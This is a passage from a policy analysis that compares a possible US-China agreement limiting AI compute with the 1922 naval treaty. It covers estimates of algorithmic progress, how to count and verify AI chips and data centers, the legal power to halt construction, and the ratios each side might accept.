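| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 | 36 | 2.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 100 | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 256 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | 3,600 | 1.1 years |

The lower numbers have more support. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates between about 3× and 4× a year and notes that they agree closely. But one, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the compute needed to run a model rather than train it, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

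The higher numbers come from looking at individual models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models with later ones that matched them on less compute. It finds yearly gains of 2× to 400× and calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks which model has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Its estimate is 16× or 60× a year, depending on how one averages the levels. This is still the right thing to measure for a treaty, because the worry is that a small developer will repeat what a large one did earlier. The small developer can often train on a stronger model's answers, which probably accounts for some of the speed.

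Progress may also be less steady than a yearly rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer that language models now use. A ceiling could therefore hold up well for years and then become useless within months of a new design. The gains were also much smaller for small runs. An earlier study found a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but the improvement at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold. A low ceiling might therefore weaken more slowly than a high one, though 10¹⁶ FLOP is far below any ceiling in the drafts.

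Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has two remedies. It lets the signatories change the thresholds, and it restricts research that would make AI more capable. But a falling threshold brings ever smaller sites under the treaty, and research is harder to observe than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of research bans on the decline still needs study.

A limit on each country's stock of chips has less of this problem if its purpose is to settle the balance between the countries. A seven-to-one advantage in chips stays seven to one when algorithms improve, if both countries get the improvements. The naval treaty also fixed a balance, and its signatories did not need to know how destructive a battleship was in absolute terms. If the purpose is to prevent a dangerous model, a stable ratio does not help much, because each year both sides can train more dangerous models on the same chips.

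### Running models, renting chips and half-built sites

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference (running finished models), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A limit on training compute would not cover that half, although it is increasingly used to run AI agents that write code and help with research.

A stock ceiling would cover inference, but less firmly than it appears to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before, because newer chips have better memory and faster links. A country at its ceiling could keep adding inference capacity by replacing its chips with newer ones. In November, Epoch AI published an index of inference performance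 that takes memory and links into account. A treaty could use something like it as a second unit, but the two sides would then have a second set of ratios to argue about.

Chips rented abroad cause a different dispute, over which country's total should include them. About 1 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China are in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies use them over the internet. American export controls generally allow this, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*. A chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could count toward the United States, Malaysia or China.

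The ratio depends heavily on whether compute is counted by location or by use. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and 72% are in the United States, the American total is about 14.4 million, which is 8 times the roughly 1.8 million inside China but only 5 times what Chinese companies use. American negotiators would probably want to count by use and Chinese negotiators by location, but use is the hardest to establish. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would answer. Even for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips.

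The two sides would also have to agree how to count unfinished sites, which matter most if a country wants credit for stopping. The naval negotiators counted partly built ships and gave almost no weight to planned ones. Epoch AI similarly includes a planned site in its database only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion. The United States would get a lot of credit under such a rule. Meta's Hyperion site alone should hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China today.

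But the chips meant for an unfinished data center can go into another building, whereas armor plate cut for one battleship was of little use elsewhere. If a treaty counted a data center by the share of its cost already spent, a finished shell would count as about a third of a working site, and the owner could still install its chips somewhere else. Counting the chips separately, wherever they are, would close this loophole. The shells would then matter only in a construction halt, or as a sign of how fast a country could expand if the treaty collapsed.

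The cut-off date could matter more than the formula, because capacity can grow quickly. Horinger went from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents between May and August 2026, when one more building opened. Colossus 2 had 1.11 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and about 1.48 million by late November. That increase, over about three months, was more than four times Horinger's August total. A company with chips in a warehouse could install them within weeks to raise its count before the cut-off, much as Japan rushed the battleship *Mutsu* into service before the 1921 Washington naval conference.

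### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: ensuring that monitored chips are used only as the agreement allows, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that no hidden chips remain. For each problem, they look for the size of site below which the available methods stop working. They find a clear threshold only for hidden chips, at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts.

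Data centers stand out in satellite images mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site can fit on 2,000 square meters of land but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-meter container. When the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

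Electricity records have a similar limit, because small data centers are hard to distinguish from other businesses by their power use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest of these. The 290 H100s that could break Scher and colleagues' ban in 100 days would be among these smaller users.

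Large sites can be hard to assess too. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. In November it cut its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. An error of that size would not matter much at a ratio of 7 to 1 but could cause trouble for a country close to its ceiling.

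Outsiders can find at least part of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had placed only 15% of AI chips in identified sites. Epoch AI has found many more since then, and on 3 December 2026 it put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, because Epoch AI works mostly from public sources and does not try to cover every small or older site.

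Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company, even when it did not know which building they were in. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those million chips were H100s and a government could use them together, they could perform 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is above every ceiling in the drafts. Hiding that many in one place would be very difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

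Some limits would therefore be much easier to check than others. A halt to building large sites comes closest to the naval case. Epoch AI could see from satellite images that Microsoft had paused the second phase of a site in Wisconsin, and each government could watch the other's sites in the same way. The images would not show new chips being installed in existing buildings. To check a ceiling on the stock of chips, inspectors would have to count them inside the buildings, which raises the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors learn more than they need to check the limit.

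### Checking what the declared chips do

Inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them in, because they would need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would be enough to verify a stock ceiling as long as the declared sites held all the chips.

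A training ceiling is harder to check because inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing. One method is to account for chip-hours. The 10-megawatt site has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000, or 3% of them. If that were the ceiling, the site's owner would have to prove how more than 97% of the chip-hours were used before inspectors could rule out a violation. At a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would not need to check the site unless it worked together with others, because all 24 million chip-hours would be far too few for a run that large.

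Owners could prove what their chips did by letting inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The inspectors would need a data center that both governments trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the links between chips. Training across many chips requires exchanging huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. If inspectors allowed fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a very slow link to the outside, the group could serve customers but not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would still need access to the site.

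Chips could also do some of the reporting themselves. To prove its location, a chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. It would sign its responses with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A more ambitious device, in a tamper-proof case beside each chip, would record samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could exchange data with. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. But they expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research, and in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still describe the technical solutions as unfinished.

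If every other method fails, inspectors can have the power turned off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because one can cut the power to a whole site from a single point and then check that it stays off. A shutdown is expensive for an owner with customers, but having it as a fallback means that governments could begin with crude methods and allow more uses as better methods became available.

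None of these methods would help much in checking a ceiling on research. The R Street Institute's objection holds up well here, because a permitted experiment and a forbidden one can use the same chips for the same length of time. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. These have exposed cheating in other fields, but they depend on people being willing to talk, and the risks of talking could be very different in the two countries.

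### Following new chips from the factory

The R Street Institute supports its case with the example of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union began a huge secret weapons program immediately after signing it, which the countries that complied did not anticipate. Could a government secretly stockpile AI chips in the same way?

New chips would be much harder to hide, because so few companies can make them. An advanced AI chip needs a giant factory, while germs can grow in a modest laboratory whose equipment also has civilian uses. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory. Inspectors at a handful of plants could register each chip as it was made and track it to a monitored site. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap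 and Barten compare include a registry of where chips are.

Smuggling shows that chips can be diverted after they leave the plant. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The smuggling did leave traces in trade records. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. No international registry tracked those chips, and the Chinese authorities had little reason to help stop the smuggling. If China had signed an agreement to limit compute, it would at least have promised to help.

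China also makes chips in its own factories, and TSMC's records would not cover them. ChinaTalk puts the total from Chinese chip companies at about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the compute China can use. Inspectors would need access to China's factories, which Beijing might consider some of its most sensitive sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years. They also say they have not worked out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

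A registry of new chips would not at first cover the million or so existing chips that nobody can account for. But those chips will wear out or become obsolete over several years, so the registry would gradually come to cover nearly all chips in use. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so each year of delay in starting the registry would add far more unregistered compute than the year before.

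## Is the threat to finish believable, and is the promise to stop?

American companies will probably finish most of the data centers they have started, so a threat to finish is easy to believe. A government promise to stop is much harder to believe, because the government does not own the sites and has no clear legal power to halt them.

### How fast the sites open

A construction halt agreed in late 2027 would come too late to stop much of what builders are working on now. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to date three stages in the life of a large American site: the first clearing of land, first power, and one gigawatt of capacity. It normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first power, for crews to install the equipment. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year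 to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), a summary of market data from the property firm JLL, reports that companies leasing space today are mostly signing for 2028.

Counts of that work differ almost ninefold. In August, JLL put it at 66 gigawatts in North America, while CBRE (2026), another property firm, counted 7.5 gigawatts for the first half of the year. Data Centre Magazine gave a figure of 25.3 gigawatts for the Americas in June. CBRE covers only eight established markets, and JLL finds 77% of the capacity under development in newer ones such as West Texas. JLL also reports 28 gigawatts that companies are building for their own use, which a count of the rental market could easily miss.

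JLL's total of 66 gigawatts is hard to reconcile with the pace of completions. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), nearly six gigawatts came online in 2025, a record. At that pace, 66 gigawatts would take eleven years, so JLL is probably counting whole campuses whose later buildings have barely begun. But the pace has picked up, with more than 3.7 gigawatts completed in two Texas markets, Dallas–Fort Worth and Austin–San Antonio, in the first half of 2026.

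### Delays and cancellations

Many data centers open late. Sightline Climate, a data firm, found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed into 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the large sites due in 2026 to be late too, because of opposition from neighbors and shortages of power and equipment.

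Cancellations are less common but rising. Early this year, Sightline was tracking 777 projects and had counted only nine cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that opponents stopped 16 American projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter alone, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments blocked eleven by refusing permission or changing the zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* puts the first-quarter figure at $130 billion, but that includes delays.

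At Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $64 billion corresponds to about 1.7 gigawatts, or about five if the $64 billion excludes servers. Either figure is small compared with most estimates of the capacity under construction, and zoning refusals usually come before construction starts.

Delay does little harm to a bargainer's position, because a site that opens in 2028 instead of 2027 is still a threat, and the diplomats get another year. Announcing more projects than will be built does more harm. Developers often announce several at once to see which gets permits and power first. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that developers have announced about 190 gigawatts since 2024. Of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026, builders were working on only about five. Those figures date from July but match the ones Sightline published in February, so they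 probably describe the start of the year. Beijing can see from satellite images which sites have foundations, and it would be right to ignore most of the rest.

### Why owners finish

Owners finish data centers because customers are waiting for the capacity. Steele reports for JLL that customers have committed to 95% of the capacity under construction in North America, and that only 1% of existing space is empty. JLL earns fees from these deals, so it has an incentive to present demand as strong, but CBRE also finds that customers lease more than 80% of new capacity before it opens. An owner who stopped halfway would still owe the lenders and probably break contracts with tenants.

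Later phases are less certain than the first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how companies can expand their compute in steps and decide at each step whether to continue. A government could stop a campus most easily between phases.

Once the chips arrive, waiting is expensive. Epoch AI puts the servers and networks for one gigawatt at $26 billion, which spread evenly over a six-year life is about $360 million a month, whether or not anyone switches them on. An owner facing that cost will install the chips as soon as possible, in another building if necessary, rather than hold them back during negotiations.

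Waiting costs much less before the chips arrive, because the shell is the cheaper part of a data center and ages slowly. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, an owner who stopped for two years could then buy about 2.2 times as much computing for the same money, though newer chips might need different cooling. A half-built data center can take the newest chips when work resumes, whereas a half-built battleship became more outdated while work stood still. This flexibility makes a halt easier for the owner to accept but worth less to a rival, because the owner can restart so easily.

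Even if American companies finished every planned site, they would have to keep spending to stay ahead, because chips installed in 2026 will need replacing around 2032.

### What would a concession buy?

Schelling's point about assurance is that a rival has no reason to concede if the building will go ahead anyway. This applies especially strongly to a program driven by thousands of private contracts.

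Suppose American companies plan to add 10 million H100-equivalents, and Beijing expects them to build 90% of that if it refuses a limit. It expects them to build 80% even if it accepts, because it doubts that Washington can make them stop. Beijing would then expect acceptance to prevent only 1 million H100-equivalents. If the companies doubled their plans and the percentages stayed the same, that number would rise to 2 million. If Congress instead passed a law that convinced Beijing that only 10% would be built after an agreement, it would rise to 8 million, even if the companies' plans stayed at 10 million.

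The numbers are invented, but they show where the United States has the most to gain. Its companies are already likely to build if there is no deal, and more construction can't raise that likelihood much. A believable way to stop would greatly increase American leverage.

### Who could stop American construction?

The president would probably look first to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets him direct private industry for national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the law allows him to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used this power during that war to ration aluminum and copper. A president might argue that he could likewise ration AI chips or electrical transformers to cut off supplies to the building sites.

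Courts might well disagree. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so judges have had little chance to define it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to speak clearly before the executive branch claims power over something of great economic importance. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The act also needs periodic renewal, and when Rozenshtein wrote in February, its latest extension ran only to September 2026.

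*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about licensing AI models. It argues that an emergency law might let a president restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but that a permanent approval system would need a new act of Congress. Its main precedent is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court rejected an environmental rule because it could have restructured the energy market without clear permission from Congress. A halt to data centers could face the same objection, since it would restructure a larger market than most.

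*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, finds that no legal instrument in force is addressed to compute providers. It recommends emergency legislation that would let an agency order these providers to interrupt particular AI activity when serious harm is imminent. This power would cover running AI systems but not data center construction.

A construction halt would be easier to defend in court than a ceiling on research, provided that Congress had authorized it. Mark and Scher say that hardware falls outside the First Amendment's protection of free speech, while software is in a gray area. If the government classified AI research as secret, it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

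For now, the executive branch is using its powers to speed up construction. Trump's executive order on data centers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, eases federal permits and offers federal land. In April 2026 he invoked the Defense Production Act to expand the energy supply, according to S&P Global. He could withdraw the land and the easier permits on his own authority, but most companies could build without them.

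Congress could authorize a halt. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expects Senate Democrats to bring forward a comprehensive AI law. Any bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A Congress less keen than the president on building would make a promise to stop more believable, as it did in 1921.

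States and counties already can and do block particular data centers. The White House plan to override state AI laws would largely leave state rules on data centers in place, according to the National Law Review. But a county that blocks a data center gets nothing from China in return, and the developer can look for another county.

### Claims for compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a rule that makes property useless can count as a taking. Developers are already making this argument in court against local governments. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a $100 million suit against Hill County, Texas, by a company that claimed the county's pause on data centers had made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless. The county soon repealed the pause and adopted new approval procedures, according to the firm's *Facing a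 Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

Other developers argue that they had already earned the right to build. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes one company that spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site in North Carolina after the county confirmed that zoning allowed it. The company is now suing to overturn the county's pause. Vorys, another law firm, says some states protect a project once its developer files a complete permit application, while others require both a permit and substantial spending. Congress could override these state rules, but that would not remove the constitutional claim.

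Nobody can say in advance how much compensation the government would owe. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court told judges to decide case by case whether a temporary building ban is a taking. For a rough estimate, suppose Washington halted 25 gigawatts after the owners had spent, on average, half of the $12 billion per gigawatt that land, buildings and utility works cost. Refunding that spending in full would take about $150 billion, or nearly $400 billion for JLL's 66 gigawatts. Courts might award far less, since the owners would keep the land and could use the chips elsewhere. Hughes did not face this cost because the government already owned its ships.

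### What Washington and the companies have promised so far

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their most capable models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord is in effect but voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing self-regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and it mentions no penalties.

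The voluntary AI safety pact that Trump unveiled is almost useless as a promise to stop building. Its four layers of control cover how companies supervise their models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, did not sign it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump said communities should oppose data centers only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor." A Chinese official who read that would believe the threat to finish the buildout and would have little reason to expect Trump to stop it.

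The companies could in theory agree among themselves to slow down, but that might be illegal. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law ordering everyone to stop would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors.

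Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most capable models. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. The law would also let government block a training run inside a company. No bill contains the plan yet, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic.

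The plan would give Washington part of what it needs for a bargain. It would let the government block training runs, so Washington could promise China a ceiling on training and enforce it at home, but it would give the government no power over construction. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on research, but Parekh notes that he now prefers to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wants to keep export controls on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs much of the plan but considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

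Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It has delayed training its next generation of models from November to January and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. These steps show that companies can stop training when they want to, but neither company gave up any data centers, and both can start again whenever they choose. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

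Senator Bernie Sanders has backed two stronger bills. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Troutman Pepper Locke 2026), which directly targets construction. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

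Either bill would make it easier to believe that America could stop. But if a moratorium applied regardless of what China did, China would get the halt without conceding anything in return. The bills may be most useful for bargaining while they are pending, because they show Beijing that there are votes for stopping but don't yet commit America to it.

### Could Beijing stop China's builders?

Beijing can probably order a halt more easily than Washington can. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, which also uses warehouses full of chips, and provinces that had once courted the miners shut them down within weeks, though some carried on in secret. Halting AI would be much harder because the central government wants the industry to grow. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state program called East Data, West Compute, which set a national target for computing capacity in 2025. By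 2023 the country had 633 large data centers, along with 60 centers for AI computing.

Chinese companies follow their own interests when Beijing lets them. The state has spent heavily on domestic chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep training on Western ones when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and full of bugs. Smuggling Western chips shows that the companies can find buyers, sellers and routes despite another country's efforts to stop them. But the rules it breaks are American, so it does not show that the companies would defy an order from Beijing. A province that had attracted a data center for its jobs and tax revenue would also have reasons to enforce a halt slowly.

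Outsiders could check part of a promise to stop. Epoch AI expects Huawei's site at Horinger to grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, and one report suggests it could eventually have as many as 50 buildings. Satellite images would show if construction there stopped.

China is so short of chips that an empty data center could mean either that Beijing had kept its promise to stop or that Huawei had no chips to put in it. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold. For the next two years, China would therefore give up little by promising to stop, and keeping that promise would be little evidence of what Beijing would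 do once it had plenty of chips. The same shortage makes a Chinese threat to outbuild the United States hard to believe before 2028.

A decision to restart construction would also be harder to detect in China than in the United States. The American government would probably have to change a law or fight a lawsuit in public, while the Chinese government could send its companies an unpublished instruction. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how Chinese companies use the American-owned chips they rent without something like a rule that makes cloud providers identify their customers.

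### Making the building conditional

A builder could strengthen its promise by arranging in advance for construction to stop if the rival agrees. NATO did something similar in 1979, when it set a date for deploying its missiles and offered talks in the meantime. Private data centers would need a legal device to make such an arrangement binding. The table gives five illustrative examples, none of which is proposed in the works named here.

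| Device (all illustrations) | If China accepts a limit | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Permits that lapse on agreement | Work stops at sites that hold them | Work continues |
| A separate license to operate | Finished sites stay switched off | The government issues the licenses |
| Federal land or money tied to talks | The support ends | The support continues |
| An option to buy unfinished sites | The government buys them and closes them | Owners finish and keep them |
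| A law that takes effect on reciprocation | The limit binds both countries | No limit applies |

Amodei proposes a power to block training, and *The Law of Stop* proposes emergency orders. Either could help enforce a deal. But the first depends on a safeguards test and the second on imminent harm, so both would apply whether or not a rival has agreed to anything.

Permits that lapse under a treaty would give owners notice before they spent their money, which should weaken later claims for compensation. But local governments issue most of the important permits, and builders already have them for the sites under construction. Lenders would also charge more for a project that a treaty could end. JLL says they already charge two to three percentage points more when the tenant has weaker credit. If a lapsing permit had the same effect on a $12 billion loan for a one-gigawatt building, it would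 add $240 million to $360 million a year in interest. Some owners would then not build, which would shrink both the program and the threat.

A **license to operate** would come later in the process. American nuclear reactors need one permit for construction and another for operation, and Mark and Scher use them as a model for licensing AI. An operating license for data centers would let construction continue during talks, so the threat would keep growing. But a company would be reluctant to order $26 billion of chips for a site that might never open. Owners might also put the chips in older buildings that did not need a license.

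Tying federal land or money to talks is the simplest option legally, because the government can attach conditions to what it provides. For example, a lease could require the site to close if a compute limit takes effect. But such conditions would have limited reach, because private companies pay for nearly all of the buildout and can decline the land.

Under an **option to buy**, the government would pay owners now for the right to purchase their unfinished sites later at an agreed price. Agreeing on the price in advance would prevent most disputes over compensation. Beijing could also see that Congress had set the money aside, which would be unusually good evidence that Washington meant to stop. But the arrangement would be expensive, perhaps costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would tempt developers to start sites in the hope of selling them.

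A **reciprocal law** would set the limit in advance and bring it into force when the president certified that China had adopted the same one. This kind of delegation has a legal basis. Mark and Scher note that in 1928 the Supreme Court let Congress give the president power to set tariffs, so long as the law supplied a clear principle to guide him. The offer would be as public as Hughes's speech, and a later president could not withdraw it by executive order. If China refused, the only change for the builders would be the risk that it might accept later.

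Owners would have a strong incentive to rush sites past the cut-off date, as Japan did with the *Mutsu*. The president would also have to judge whether China had complied, using satellite images that show how many buildings there are but not what is inside. A president who disliked the deal could refuse to certify anything, so Beijing would still need to trust whoever held the office. Until January 2029, the bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

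## Would the weaker side accept a smaller share, and at what price?

Even if the United States could stop its builders, China would still have to prefer a deal to no deal. In 1922, Japan accepted 60% of American naval strength. At Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1, China has about 11% of American compute, so a treaty that froze both countries' compute at current levels would leave China with a much smaller share than Japan accepted.

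### What each deal would ask

If China's present stock of AI chips is 1 unit, the American stock is 9. Equal stocks would look fairest but be hardest to reach. If both countries came down to China's level, the United States would give up eight of every nine chips. If both went up to the American level, China would need eight more units, which it cannot make and which Washington mostly won't let it buy. They could meet at 5 units, but American owners would then have to retire 44% of their chips while China quintupled its stock.

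A fixed ratio leaves China more room to grow. If the American stock stayed at 9 units, China could increase its stock to 5.4 units under the naval ratio of 5 to 3, or to 3 units under a ratio of 3 to 1. Negotiators could also apply a ratio to stocks that keep growing, but if both countries tripled their stocks at 9 to 1, the American advantage would grow from 8 units to 24.

A freeze at current compute levels would not require anyone to scrap chips. The United States would give up its planned growth, and China would give up the hope of catching up. How bad that is for China depends on how the ratio of US to Chinese compute would have changed without a freeze.

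The two countries could instead accept equal ceilings on the compute they use for frontier research and keep their unequal stocks. If each could use 0.5 units for research, that would be half of China's compute and about 6% of the United States'. The rest could go to customers, the economy and the military, where the United States would have 8.5 units to China's 0.5, a 17 to 1 advantage.

| Terms | What the United States would do | What China would do |
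|---|---|---|
| Equal stocks of 5 | Retire 44% of its chips | Acquire four more units |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, American stock held at 9 | Stop growing and let China grow more than fivefold | Accept 60% |
| Freeze | Stop growing | Stop growing and accept 11% |
| Equal research ceilings of 0.5 | Hold research to 6% of its compute | Hold research to 50% of its compute and accept 17 to 1 in everything else |

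Two detailed plans put both countries under the same rules. Scher and colleagues would apply their training thresholds to every signatory. In Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each side would declare its compute during the pause, inspectors would count chips, and training would run only in audited clusters.

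*Agreements Have a Clock* also identifies a weakness in such pauses. Compute keeps growing while everyone complies, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to make a secret advance. This problem would be worse for the side with fewer chips. Suppose a forbidden advance would take nine months on all of China's chips and one month on all the American chips, assuming the work spreads perfectly across them. If both stocks doubled during the pause, those times would fall to four and a half months and about two weeks. Equal ceilings would therefore leave China much less time to catch an American violation than the United States would have to catch a Chinese one, so Beijing might also ask for a limit on stocks.

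### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI and asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry took this as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

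The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Qi (2026) quoted experts in the state-run Global Times who thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't shared the aim of containing China (*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

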